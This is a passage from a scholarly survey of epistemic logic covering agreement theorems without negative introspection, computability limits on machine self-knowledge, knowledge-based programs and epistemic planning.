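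Dana's sets have the same structure as Watson's, but the theorem protects her much less. It assumes that an agent acts on the states she leaves open, and in the bad world Dana leaves both worlds open only in the sense that nothing she *knows* excludes either. She is certain that her car is where she parked it and would bet on this at any odds, so the set she acts on is {good} in both worlds. In the bad world, that set does not contain the true state. The harmless cases are therefore those in which an agent misses information, and an agent with a false conviction can still lose heavily.

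### Which theorems survive

It can be common knowledge between Rosa and the broker that they are betting, but not that their probabilities differ. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that when there are finitely many states, Aumann's theorem needs only factivity and positive introspection. He also covered infinite cases in which everything an agent knows in a state follows from finitely many pieces of information.

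The proof for finitely many states recovers a partition that the agent may not be aware of. Let C be the smallest event that contains the true state and that everyone knows whenever it occurs. Suppose her posterior for A is q throughout C.

1. Group the states in C according to her set P(ω). These groups do not overlap.
2. By factivity and positive introspection, each set P(ω) consists of ω's own group and possibly some other groups, whose sets are all smaller.
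3. Take a group whose set contains no smaller one. The set is then just the group itself, so the probability of A given the group is q.
4. Now take a set that contains other groups, and suppose that the probability of A given each of those is already known to be q. The probability given the whole set is also q. Subtracting the other groups leaves q for the set's own group.
5. Repeating this for larger and larger sets gives q for every group in C. Since the groups do not overlap, the probability of A given C is q.

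The same argument applies to everyone else, and since they all share a prior, their posteriors must be equal.

The subtraction at line 4 explains why Rosa can still lose her bet. Common knowledge of a posterior gives equations, and subtracting one equation from another gives a further equation. Common knowledge that she accepts a bet gives only inequalities, which subtraction need not preserve. Her total gain is 0.1 over {a, b}, 0.1 over {b, c} and 1 in b, all positive. The first two totals both include the gain in b, so her total over all three states is 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. Her posterior for b is not common knowledge either, since it is 1/2 in a and c but 1 in b.

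Samet showed that even factivity can be dropped if the prior gives probability 0 to states in which an agent "knows" something false, and if every agent always considers at least one state possible.

Without positive introspection, Aumann's theorem can fail. Three states from a larger example in Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* are enough to show this. Let the three states be equally likely, and let F be the event {1, 3}.

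| State | Left open by Alice | Alice's posterior for F | Left open by Ben | Ben's posterior for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | {2, 3} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 2/3 |

Each person's posterior is the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge, yet they differ from each other. Alice lacks positive introspection in state 3. She knows that the state is not 1, but she considers state 2 possible, and in state 2 she would not know this.

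Geanakoplos had looked for the exact condition that rules out such disagreements. He called an agent's sets *balanced* if, for every event that she always knows when it occurs, there is a way of giving each of her sets a weight, possibly negative, so that

- for every state inside the event, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1, and
- for every state outside the event, they add up to 0.

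Rosa's sets are balanced. For the event that contains all three states, {a, b} and {b, c} each get a weight of 1, and {b} gets −1 to correct for counting b twice. Geanakoplos claimed that factivity and balance together guarantee agreement.

Lederman found a counterexample by adding two states to the table above. Alice leaves {4, 5} open in state 4 and all five states open in state 5, while Ben leaves {4, 5} open in both. For the event {1, 2, 3}, Alice's sets now count as balanced if the set of all five states gets a weight of 1 and {4, 5} gets −1. But she has neither set in states 1, 2 or 3, where she and Ben still disagree as before. Lederman's repair, *local balance*, allows weights only on sets that the agent could have if the event occurred. With finitely many states, every agent who satisfies factivity and positive introspection is locally balanced, so the corrected theorem covers Samet's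 result for finite models. It also applies to some infinite models, where Samet showed in 1992 that factivity and positive introspection are not enough.

Lederman also shows that another of Aumann's results depends on axiom 5. Aumann proved in 1987 that players who have partitions, a common prior, and common knowledge of the game and of one another's rationality will play a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player could do better on average by departing from her part. Lederman's example has three equally likely states, a, b and c. One player always knows the state and plays "up" in a and c and "down" in b. The other has Rosa's information and chooses between "left" and "right".

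| | Opponent plays "up" | Opponent plays "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from "left" | 0 | 3 |
| Payoff from "right" | 2 | 0 |

In a and c she thinks "up" and "down" equally likely, so she expects 1.5 from "left" and 1 from "right". In b she is sure of "down". She therefore always plays "left", which gives her 1 on average, although always playing "right" would give her 4/3.

The table below shows which results hold without axiom 5 if there are finitely many states and the agents share a prior and satisfy factivity and positive introspection.

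| Result for agents with partitions | Does it survive? | Further condition that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot commonly know that their posteriors differ | yes | none |
| They cannot commonly know that they are betting against one another | no | balance without negative weights |
| They do not speculate in equilibrium, even if the bets are not common knowledge | no | nestedness |
| More information never lowers an agent's average payoff | no | nestedness |
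| Rational players play a correlated equilibrium | no | balance without negative weights, if players know their own actions |

Some economists and philosophers have tried to extend Aumann's theorem from probabilities to decisions of any kind. Liu does this with a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would make the same decision on the information she has in each of several states should also make it when she knows only that one of those states obtains. Liu proves that people make the same decision if their information is suitably structured, they all follow one decision procedure that obeys this principle, and their decisions are common information among them. In his illustration, the decision-makers are copies of a single AI system that constantly share their choices.

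Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, objects that early theorems of this sort compared how much an agent knows in one state with how much she knows in another. Partitions do not permit this comparison because no cell contains another, so an agent with a partition never knows strictly more in one state than in another. Samet's own version compares what different people know in the same state. Axiom 5 therefore excludes cases like Dana's, who knows more when her car is safe than when a thief has taken it, and philosophers reject the axiom largely because of such cases.

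### Conditioning on evidence or on having it

Rosa loses money because she updates by conditioning on P(ω), the states her evidence leaves open. She could instead condition on the event that she *has* this evidence, which is {ω′ : P(ω′) = P(ω)}. The two rules are equivalent for anyone whose information forms a partition. But P(ω) is different in each of Rosa's three states, so the alternative rule would always make her certain of the true state. She would accept the bet only in b and gain 1/3 on average. Philosophers including Matthias Hild, Aaron Bronfman, Dmitri Gallow, Bernhard Salow and Nilanjan Das have debated whether an agent with evidence like Rosa's should condition on it.

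One argument for the alternative rule is based on the plan Rosa should make before reading the reports. A plan assigns an action to each set she might end up with, so she acts the same way in all states that give her the same set. Her average payoff is highest if, for each such group of states, she chooses the action that is best given that the true state is in the group. She would choose these actions if she conditioned on having her evidence. Conditioning on the evidence itself can make her depart from the best plan, as it does with the bet.

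Another argument for partitions is that without one, people can predict which way their evidence will change their minds. Before reading anything, Rosa gives a probability of 1/3 to both drugs working. If she conditions on her evidence, this rises to 1/2 in a and c and to 1 in b. So she knows in advance that the reports will make her more optimistic whatever they contain, and she could become more confident in any company she chose just by reading about it. A partition rules this out because her possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, always average to her prior.

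One objection to the alternative rule is that it goes beyond the evidence. In a, nothing Rosa remembers counts against b, yet the rule makes her certain that b is false. Lederman holds that agents should condition on their information, not on the event of having it. Agents may also be unable to follow the rule. "If your information leaves both worlds open, conclude that the car is gone" would be an excellent plan for Dana, since her information leaves both worlds open only when a thief has taken the car. But she will never carry it out, because she cannot tell when it applies. If rational updating requires only what an agent can do from her own point of view, she is not irrational merely because she departs from the plan with the highest average payoff.

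Whether people condition on what they believe or on the fact that they believe it also affects what it means to share a prior. Lederman discusses a 1999 agreement theorem by Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring for agents who may have false beliefs, which uses the second rule. Suppose there are two states, each with a prior probability of 1/2. One person is certain of the second state whichever is true, and another is always certain of the first. If each conditions the prior on what she believes, she ends up with the certainty she has, so the two share a prior and still disagree openly. On Bonanno and Nehring's definition they do not share a prior, because each has the same beliefs in both states, and conditioning on having them would leave her probability for each state at 1/2.

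Lederman points out that this definition forces a shared prior to give probability 0 to every state in which anyone is mistaken. The agents' probabilities then behave as if everyone had a partition, even though the model formally allows false beliefs.

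## Agents with limited computing power

Economists often defend partitions by imagining an agent who draws every inference she can. If the agent is a computer program, it can never work out some facts about its own ignorance, however long it reasons. A program that knows basic arithmetic and all its consequences cannot satisfy axiom 5, even if it has perfect sensors and never makes a mistake.

### Listing and deciding

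A set of sentences is *recursively enumerable* if some program, which may run forever, eventually lists every sentence in the set and no others. A set is *decidable* if some program can take any sentence and correctly determine, in finite time, whether it belongs to the set. Every decidable set is recursively enumerable, because a program can test all sentences in turn and print those that pass. But some recursively enumerable sets are not decidable. A sentence that has not yet appeared on an endless list may still appear later, so the list alone may never show that a sentence is not in the set.

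The standard example is the set of programs that eventually stop. A computer can list them by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and printing the number of each one that stops. But no program can decide which ones stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to its own code, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it will not. The test would be wrong about that program.

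This result goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. A Turing machine is his mathematical model of a computer, with an unlimited tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol. The machine's internal state and the symbol it is scanning completely determine what it does next (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*).

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) treats a machine's knowledge as what it would print if asked to list what it knows. The list is recursively enumerable as long as nothing outside disturbs the machine. A machine might print nothing, every sentence (in which case its "knowledge" would not be factive), or exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

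### Why the list cannot include all its own gaps

Suppose that a machine's knowledge is recursively enumerable and satisfies factivity and axiom 5. To find out whether it knows p, someone can watch the list for p and for ¬Kp:

1. If the machine knows p, then p appears.
2. If it does not know p, then by axiom 5 it knows ¬Kp, so ¬Kp appears.
3. By factivity, ¬Kp appears only if the machine does not know p, so the two sentences never both appear.

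Exactly one of them eventually appears, so this procedure decides what the machine knows. Now suppose the machine knows basic arithmetic and everything that follows from it. Assigning code numbers to programs and their steps turns "program n stops" into a sentence of arithmetic.

4. If program n stops, a record of its run is a finite calculation, and basic arithmetic proves that it stops. So the machine knows this.
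5. If program n never stops, then by factivity the machine does not know that it stops.
6. Deciding what the machine knows would therefore decide which programs stop, which is impossible.

Axiom 5 must therefore fail for some program that never stops. The machine does not know that this program stops, and it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

Positive introspection doesn't cause this difficulty, because whenever the machine prints p, it can also print Kp. But it can never safely print ¬Kp, because it might still print p later.

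Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson published a result of this kind in 1994, in the special issue that Bacharach and Mongin edited. Their machine starts with factual and mathematical knowledge, including a formal theory of arithmetic. Its knowledge is recursively enumerable, it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and whenever it knows p, it knows that it knows p. Shin and Williamson found that the logic of such knowledge is S4, and they used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that such knowledge cannot satisfy axiom 5.

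Gödel's first theorem is closely related to the undecidability result. It implies that if a program can list the theorems of a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic, some arithmetical sentence is neither provable nor refutable in that theory. If every sentence were provable or refutable, a program could decide whether a given sentence is provable by listing theorems until the sentence or its negation appeared. Axiom 5 would make the machine's knowledge complete in a similar way, since for every p the machine would know whether it knows p.

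This objection applies to the ideal reasoners that defenders of axiom 5 usually have in mind. Bob could work out which state he was in by reflecting that he did not know the answer, but a machine still searching for a proof cannot begin that reasoning because it cannot determine that the search will fail.

### What S5 implies about everything else

The theorems of S5 are decidable, so the difficulty is not that the logic is too complicated to use. In *Some computational constraints in epistemic logic*, which first appeared in 2004, Williamson (2016) distinguishes the complexity of a logic from the limits it places on the reasoning of the agents it describes. He examines whether a logic of knowledge restricts what an agent can think about matters unrelated to knowledge.

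S5 excludes some agents that only record what they have seen. An agent could run all programs side by side and add "program n stops" to its theory whenever program n stops. It needs no arithmetic for this, only a separate sentence for each program. Its theory of programs is recursively enumerable but not decidable. If the agent satisfied S5 and a program could list its overall theory, that theory would be decidable, and so would the part about programs. Since that part is not decidable, an agent of this kind whose overall theory can be listed by a program cannot satisfy S5.

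Williamson turns this into two conditions on a logic:

- *R.e. conservativeness.* Take any recursively enumerable theory stated without K. The logic must allow an agent to have a recursively enumerable overall theory that adds sentences about its own knowledge but no new sentences without K.
- *R.e. quasi-conservativeness.* The same must hold whenever the original theory is consistent.

All the logics in the table include closure under known implication. In those without factivity, the operator is more naturally read as belief.

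| Logic | Further principles | Conditions it meets |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | factivity and axiom 5 | neither |
| S4 | factivity and axiom 4 | the weaker one |
| Grz | those of S4, with one more from the study of provability | the weaker one |
| KDE | consistency and axiom 5 | the weaker one |
| K4 | axiom 4 | both |
| KE | axiom 5 | both |

S4 cannot meet the stronger condition because nobody can know an inconsistent theory.

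The rows for KDE and KE are surprising, since both logics include axiom 5. They avoid the problem because they allow an agent to be wrong about its own beliefs. The agent that watches programs could believe, of every program, "I do not believe that it stops". Axiom 5 requires this belief for programs that never stop, and for those programs it is correct. For a program that has stopped, the agent believes that the program stops and also believes, falsely, that it has no such belief. These two beliefs are consistent with each other.

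Adding positive introspection to KDE excludes this mistake and gives KD45, the usual logic of belief. The decidability argument then works without factivity:

1. If the agent believes p, then it believes Bp, so Bp is among its beliefs.
2. If it does not believe p, then it believes ¬Bp, so ¬Bp is among its beliefs.
3. Its beliefs are consistent, so they never include both.

If a machine can list its beliefs and satisfies KD45, then for any sentence, the list will eventually include either that the machine believes it or that the machine doesn't. Waiting for one or the other decides what the machine believes. But every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic is undecidable, whether or not it is true. So a machine that can list its beliefs cannot satisfy KD45 if those beliefs include arithmetic and its consequences. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives a similar argument for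 an agent whose only beliefs about the world are theorems of logic, and concludes that negative introspection for belief cannot be algorithmic.

This objection therefore still applies if we respond to Dana's stolen car by using KD45 for belief instead of S5 for knowledge. KD45 allows her to be mistaken about the car, but it still requires her to have a complete overview of what she believes.

### "I know that this is false"

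*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* criticises S5 on different grounds. The paper, by Seth Ahrenbach, concerns agents who can consider sentences about their own knowledge of those very sentences, such as "If I know that this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". Let r be a sentence equivalent to Kr → p, where p can be anything at all, including "1 + 1 = 3". S5 then proves p:

1. r ↔ (Kr → p) (how r was chosen)
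2. Kr → K(Kr → p) (line 1, which the agent knows, and closure)
3. Kr → (KKr → Kp) (line 2, by closure)
4. Kr → Kp (line 3, by positive introspection)
5. Kr → p (line 4, by factivity)
6. r (lines 1 and 5)
7. Kr (line 6, since the agent knows every theorem)
8. p (lines 5 and 7)

The derivation adapts a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it can prove p itself. Such a system therefore cannot prove in general that its theorems are true, whereas S5 takes as an axiom that whatever is known is true.

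Axiom 5 matters here only because positive introspection can be derived from it. Ahrenbach therefore finds that Hintikka's S4 also fails, as does KD45, where consistency takes the place of factivity. He proposes two logics that drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief but keep factivity and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. In one, an agent who believes p does not believe that she does not know p.

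Dropping positive introspection does not solve the problem. Let q be the sentence "I know that this is false", so that q is equivalent to K¬q.

1. K¬q → ¬q (factivity)
2. q → ¬q (line 1, since q is equivalent to K¬q)
3. ¬q (line 2)
4. K¬q (line 3, since the agent knows every theorem)
5. q (line 4), which contradicts line 3

This is a version of the paradox of the knower. The proof doesn't use either introspection principle or closure. The negation of q amounts to "I do not know this", and Ahrenbach's account of self-reference covers that sentence. His two logics keep everything the proof needs, so they also become inconsistent once the language contains that sentence. He shows that Löb's theorem fails for belief in a small possible-worlds model, but in a model with reflexive accessibility, no set of worlds can be the set where q is true.

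Ahrenbach argues that theorists cannot simply exclude self-reference, since they already use it to define common knowledge: p is common knowledge when p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. But that definition always has a solution. In Mia and Leo's case, the solution is built from sets of states like C, each of which is a union of Mia's cells and also a union of Leo's. Theorists can therefore accept this definition without accepting q, which has no solution.

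Whether q can be formed depends on the language. In *Iterated Attitudes*, Williamson (1998) points out that Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences works for a predicate, which applies to the *name* of a sentence, as in "'Snow is white' is known". K is an operator, which attaches to the sentence itself. Williamson compares it with a redundant operator, such as "it is the case that", which obeys closure and positive introspection and applies to every theorem. If Gödel's method worked for operators, some sentence S would be equivalent to "it is not the case that S", and ordinary logic would be inconsistent.

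Perlis (1988), in *Languages with self-reference II*, shows that logics that treat knowledge as an operator are no safer from paradox than those that treat it as a predicate, once both have equal powers of self-reference. People can say "I know that this is false", so a complete theory of their knowledge has to restrict factivity, or the rule that they know every theorem, or the sentences to which these two principles apply. Philosophers who reject axiom 5 face this problem as much as those who accept it.

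### A machine that knows its own code

The same paradox arises in ordinary arithmetic for a machine that knows its own program. Suppose program number e lists everything the machine knows, and the machine knows this. Gödel's method yields an arithmetical sentence g that is true exactly when program e never lists g. This sentence is about numbers and does not contain K, so it certainly exists.

1. K(g ↔ ¬Kg) (arithmetic, and the machine's knowledge of its code)
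2. K(Kg → g) (the machine knows that its knowledge is factive)
3. K¬Kg (lines 1 and 2: if it knew g, g would be true, and then it would not know g)
4. Kg (lines 1 and 3)
5. ¬Kg (line 3, by factivity), which contradicts line 4

A factive machine, meaning one whose knowledge is all true, therefore cannot know both its own code and that its knowledge is factive. William Reinhardt proved a formal version of this in the 1980s. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a factive machine that knows its own code but does not know that its knowledge is factive.

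The construction has three steps:

1. For each number n, write down a theory that contains Peano arithmetic, closure, positive introspection and the claim that program n lists what the machine knows. Include the claim that the machine knows each of these axioms.
2. Some program lists the consequences of this theory, and its number can be computed from n.
3. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is an n for which program n itself lists exactly the consequences of the theory about program n. Let the machine know those consequences and nothing else.

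The theory's axioms about program n are then true of the machine. The theory's other axioms are also true, so all its theorems are true and the machine's knowledge is factive.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes this kind of solution as a change to the rule that theorems are known. Factivity remains an axiom, but the machine does not have to know it. The fourth line of the knower paradox is then unjustified, because it states that the agent knows something proved from factivity.

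Timothy Carlson had already found the opposite compromise, in which a machine knows that its knowledge is factive and that it is *some* program, but not which one. *Self-referential theories* (2020) adds that a machine's ability to know it is a machine depends little on arbitrary choices in the background theory. These results undermine an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human minds are not machines. One version of the argument is that people can vouch for their own consistency, whereas a consistent machine cannot prove its own, by Gödel's second theorem. Williamson replies that "I am consistent" and "the machine with this program is consistent" are different claims even if I am that machine. I could prove the first without being able to prove the second, because I might not know which machine I am.

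Axiom 5 still fails if we drop the assumption that the machine knows it is factive. Alexander's machine does not know g, because if it did, g would be true and the machine would not know it. It also does not know that it does not know g, because if it did, it could infer g from line 1. The same reasoning applies to every factive machine that obeys closure and knows its own code.

Alexander's machine cannot recognise any of its ignorance. If it knew that it did not know some particular sentence, it could infer that its own system was consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* makes the corresponding point about provability, for which negative introspection is false in every instance. Carlson's machine can recognise some of its ignorance, because it knows that whatever it knows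 is true and can therefore conclude that it does not know that 0 = 1.

Alexander also describes groups of machines that can know, to a limited extent, that one another's knowledge is factive. In one group, each machine knows the exact code of every machine, including itself, and knows that the knowledge of the machines ranked below it is factive.

### Programs that stop looking

The decidability argument does not apply to many useful systems, because it concerns a machine that can list new knowledge forever and knows every consequence of basic arithmetic. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* grants that a finite database can satisfy negative introspection. For example, if someone asks a timetable program for a train that is not in its records, its search through all of them always ends, and it reports that it found nothing.

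The records need not be finite if the agent's theory is decidable, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. An agent whose theory goes no further than this can test whether any sentence follows from it, and add "I do not know this" to the theory if the sentence does not. Finite memory has a similar effect, since a physical computer cannot store an infinite list of theorems.

The argument fails for a different reason when knowledge is defined in terms of local states, because what a component knows in this sense is usually not recursively enumerable. All truths of arithmetic hold at every point of every system, so every component, even a wire, knows them all, and no program could list them. This is an extreme case of logical omniscience. The contradiction does not arise because it requires a machine that can print everything it knows.

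### Implicit and algorithmic knowledge

Sometimes a component does need to act on what it knows. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) therefore keeps the S5 notion, which it calls implicit knowledge, and adds a second notion for what a component can compute. The component's local state now consists of an algorithm and some data. Given a sentence p and the data, the algorithm must stop and answer "Yes", "No" or "?". The component has *algorithmic* knowledge of p, written Xp, if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the component does not know p, not that p is false, and "?" means that it cannot tell whether it knows p.

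Including the algorithm in the local state rules out a trivial solution. For any yes-or-no question, either the algorithm that always answers "Yes" or the one that always answers "No" is right, but a component that could run both would still need a way to determine which answer is correct.

The definition does not require the algorithm's answers to be correct, so algorithmic knowledge can be mere belief. An algorithm is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the component implicitly knows p and "No" only when it does not. It is *complete* if it never answers "?". An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound but useless. If an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide, and axiom 5 holds for both.

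In general, only a mixed version of axiom 5 is guaranteed:

> ¬Xp → K¬Xp

A component that has not computed p implicitly knows that it has not, because the algorithm's answer depends only on the local state. But the component may be unable to compute this fact.

A designer can often add negative introspection to a component that lacks it. Since the algorithm always stops, she can add a rule for the question "Do I lack algorithmic knowledge of p?" The program runs the algorithm on p and answers "Yes" unless the result is "Yes". Then ¬Xp → X¬Xp, which is axiom 5 for algorithmic knowledge. But an algorithm that always stops also makes the component's algorithmic knowledge decidable, so if the algorithm is sound, it must miss some consequences of basic arithmetic. The component therefore satisfies axiom 5, but its knowledge is not closed under logical consequence, so it does not satisfy S5 as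 a whole.

Hector Levesque separated implicit from explicit belief in 1984, partly for reasons of speed. Even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that always determines whether one follows from another. Levesque's logic of explicit belief uses a more restricted notion of consequence, which a knowledge base can check in polynomial time if the statements are in a standard form. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, such a knowledge base answers "Yes" when the check succeeds and "?" otherwise. It never gives a wrong "Yes", but it misses some conclusions that do follow. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) stresses that the conclusions a machine can act on depend on how it is specified to reason, as well as on the information it has.

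Encryption shows how much the two kinds of knowledge can differ. An eavesdropper may intercept an encrypted message that could have come from only one original text. She implicitly knows what the message says, but without the key she would need an enormous amount of computing power to work it out. By positive introspection, she also implicitly knows that she knows what it says, but this doesn't help her decrypt it. Similarly, two blackjack players can have seen the same cards while only the expert works out what they imply about the next one.

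The difference also affects the earlier example of a sender that repeats a bit until an acknowledgement arrives. Suppose a third component sends the sender a message that could exist only if the receiver already had the bit. The sender now implicitly knows that the bit has arrived, but its program checks only for an acknowledgement, so it keeps sending the bit. Halpern and colleagues conclude that designers who say "once A knows that B has the message, A stops" often mean algorithmic knowledge. This weakens the claim that S5 makes precise what engineers already mean by "know".

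S5 can still be useful for designing agents with limited computing power. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* recommends implicit knowledge for specifying what a system should achieve and computed knowledge for describing what its agents can use. A designer might first write an instruction like "if you do not know that the valve is closed, wait", and then look for an algorithm that carries it out. Halpern and colleagues point out that a program contains only finitely many such tests, so the algorithm has to be sound and complete only for those sentences, in the states where the program checks them. If the valve has a reliable sensor, a simple lookup may be enough, even if no algorithm could decide everything that follows from the agent's information.

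## Choosing a logic for artificial agents

Computer scientists call a program knowledge-based if its instructions can depend on what the agent knows, as in "if you do not know that the valve is closed, wait." Ordinary programs test only the values of variables, such as whether x = 0. The designer of a knowledge-based program can leave open how the agent learns that the valve is closed, so *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) treats these programs as specifications that ordinary programs may implement.

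### Programs that test for ignorance

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give the example of an agent that looks after a system with three components. For each component in turn, it follows two instructions:

- If you do not know whether the component works, test it.
- If you know that the component is broken, repair it.

Suppose the agent starts out knowing that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken.

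1. The agent can infer that component 1 is broken, so it repairs it without a test.
2. It does not know whether component 2 works, so it tests it.
3. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs component 3 without a test.
4. If component 2 is broken, the agent repairs it. Component 3 may or may not work, so the agent tests it and repairs it if necessary.

As in any S5 model, the agent's knowledge here consists of the set of states the agent has not ruled out. Whether it knows that component 2 works depends only on this set, not on which state in the set is actual. The agent can therefore always tell which instruction applies.

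*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) requires every test in an agent's program to be local, meaning that the agent's own state determines the result. If a test t is local and knowledge depends on local states, then t → Kt and ¬t → K¬t. When t is the test "I know p", these formulas become Kp → KKp and ¬Kp → K¬Kp, which are axioms 4 and 5. A machine that carries out the instruction "if you do not know p, ask" must therefore satisfy axiom 5 for p.

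The controller is in the same state whether its sensor works and reads "safe" or is broken and always reads "safe". On the normal-conditions account, which does not satisfy the axiom, whether the controller knows that the plant is safe still depends on whether the sensor works. No program can follow the rule "if you do not know that the plant is safe, sound the alarm" in this sense of "know", because it would have to act differently in the same state. For the same reason, Dana cannot use the advice "if you do not know where your car is, ask" after the theft.

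As Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, explains, the result of a knowledge test depends on which runs are possible. But the program helps to determine this, so the definition looks circular. The solution is to look for a system that fits the program: if we use that system to evaluate the knowledge tests, the resulting behaviour must produce exactly the runs in the system. Some programs have one such system, while others have several or none:

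- No system fits "if you know that you will never switch on the lamp, switch it on". An agent that never switched it on would know this, and would then have to switch it on. An agent that did switch it on would have had no such knowledge to act on.
- Two systems fit "if you know that you will switch on the lamp, switch it on". The agent switches it on in one and never does so in the other.

Knowledge tests also make a program's behavior depend on the designer's assumptions. In one of Halpern's examples, an agent adds 1 to y whenever it knows that x = 0, but it cannot observe x. If x can start at any value, the agent never knows that x = 0, and y stays at 0. If the designer rules out every starting value except 0, the agent always knows that x = 0, and y grows at every step. Ruling out starting conditions for an ordinary program only removes some of its runs, but here it creates a new one.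 An engineer who leaves broken sensors out of a model may therefore change what a knowledge-based program does, as well as what it is said to know.

To obtain a program that a machine can run, the designer replaces each knowledge test with a condition on the agent's own variables. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a partly automated way to find these conditions. The resulting program can be much longer than the original. Lang and Zanuttini compare knowledge-based programs with plans that branch only on the latest observation. With n true-or-false variables there are 2ⁿ states, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets of states that an agent might consider possible. A short knowledge-based program can run for that many steps and then stop. An ordinary plan of length L has at most 2ⁿ · L combinations of variable values and positions in the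 plan, so L must be enormous for the plan to run that long and still stop. However, the agent has to make more deductions while running the shorter program.

### Conclusions drawn from not believing something

An agent can also treat its own lack of a belief as evidence about the world. Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic for this kind of reasoning in 1985, and Hector Levesque introduced a logic of "only knowing" in 1990. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (Halpern and Lakemeyer, 2001) extends Levesque's logic to several agents.

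Suppose that all an agent believes is the rule "Tweety flies, unless I believe that Tweety does not fly". If p is the proposition that Tweety flies, the rule is ¬B¬p → p. In Levesque's logic, "all the agent believes is the rule" means that the worlds compatible with its beliefs are exactly those where the rule is true. Only two worlds matter here, one where Tweety flies and one where it does not.

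1. Suppose the agent believed that Tweety does not fly. The rule would then be true in both worlds, because it makes an exception for this belief. Both worlds would be compatible with the agent's beliefs, so it would not believe that Tweety does not fly after all.
2. So the agent does not believe that Tweety does not fly. The rule is then true only in the world where Tweety flies.
3. Only that world is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so it believes that Tweety flies.

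Moore's definition of an ideal reasoner's beliefs includes negative introspection for belief. He calls a set of beliefs *stable* if it contains everything that follows from it, contains Bp whenever it contains p, and contains ¬Bp whenever it does not contain p.

If the agent later learns that Tweety does not fly, it gives up its earlier conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

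The conclusion can also be false, since Tweety might be a penguin. Dana may follow a similar rule, that her car is where she left it unless she believes someone has moved it. After the theft, she is right that she has no such belief but wrong about where the car is. Factivity would rule out this mistake, so Halpern and Lakemeyer use K45, which is KD45 without the requirement that beliefs be consistent.

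An agent that reasons this way has to work out what does *not* follow from its information, so the earlier argument about decidability applies to it. A program can do this for formulas without quantifiers, and Halpern and Lakemeyer show that testing validity in their logic is no harder than in K45 with several agents. Levesque's axioms depend on which formulas are consistent, and no program can always determine this for formulas with quantifiers.

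### Planning around what others know

In epistemic planning, a program looks for a series of actions that will achieve a goal, which may concern what agents know. A delivery robot might need the recipient, but nobody else, to know a locker's code. Most planners of this kind use dynamic epistemic logic, in which a model of possible worlds represents what each agent knows and a second model represents an action, including who can observe it. Combining the two gives a model of the situation after the action.

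S5 suits this method of updating a model when agents learn only from reliable sensors and truthful messages. Each world of the new model is a pair of an old world and an event. One pair is accessible from another exactly when its world is accessible from the other's world and its event is accessible from the other's event. If both original accessibility relations are equivalence relations, as S5 requires, so is the new one. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, call planning well understood when agents have incomplete knowledge, but say there is no established theory of how to update such a model when an agent discovers that one of its beliefs is false.

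The method breaks down when an agent is deceived. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup, and a visitor does not know which side is up. Somebody tells her that it is tails, and she believes it. Then she lifts the cup. If each piece of information only removes the worlds that conflict with it from those compatible with her beliefs, no worlds remain, because the false report removed the heads worlds and seeing the coin removes the tails worlds.

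| Stage | Worlds compatible with her beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lie | heads, tails | She has no opinion. |
| After the lie | tails | She wrongly believes that it is tails. |
| After she sees the coin | none | She believes everything, including contradictions. |

After the lie, the model is no longer an S5 model, because the actual world is no longer accessible from itself. The second stage fits KD45, so planning researchers who want to represent false beliefs often choose that logic. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) gives this reason for using it. The planner MEPK, from *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018), accepts any KD45 formula as a goal or as part of an action. KD45 also appears in research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) constructs a perspective for each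 character and shows that the resulting beliefs obey KD45. They satisfy axiom 5 because constructing a character's perspective again from within that perspective changes nothing.

An agent can form a false belief without being lied to. If a robot looks at a coin under a cup while a visitor is sure that nobody has touched the cup, she wrongly believes that the robot does not know which side is up. S5 can represent this scene only if she considers it possible that the robot has looked.

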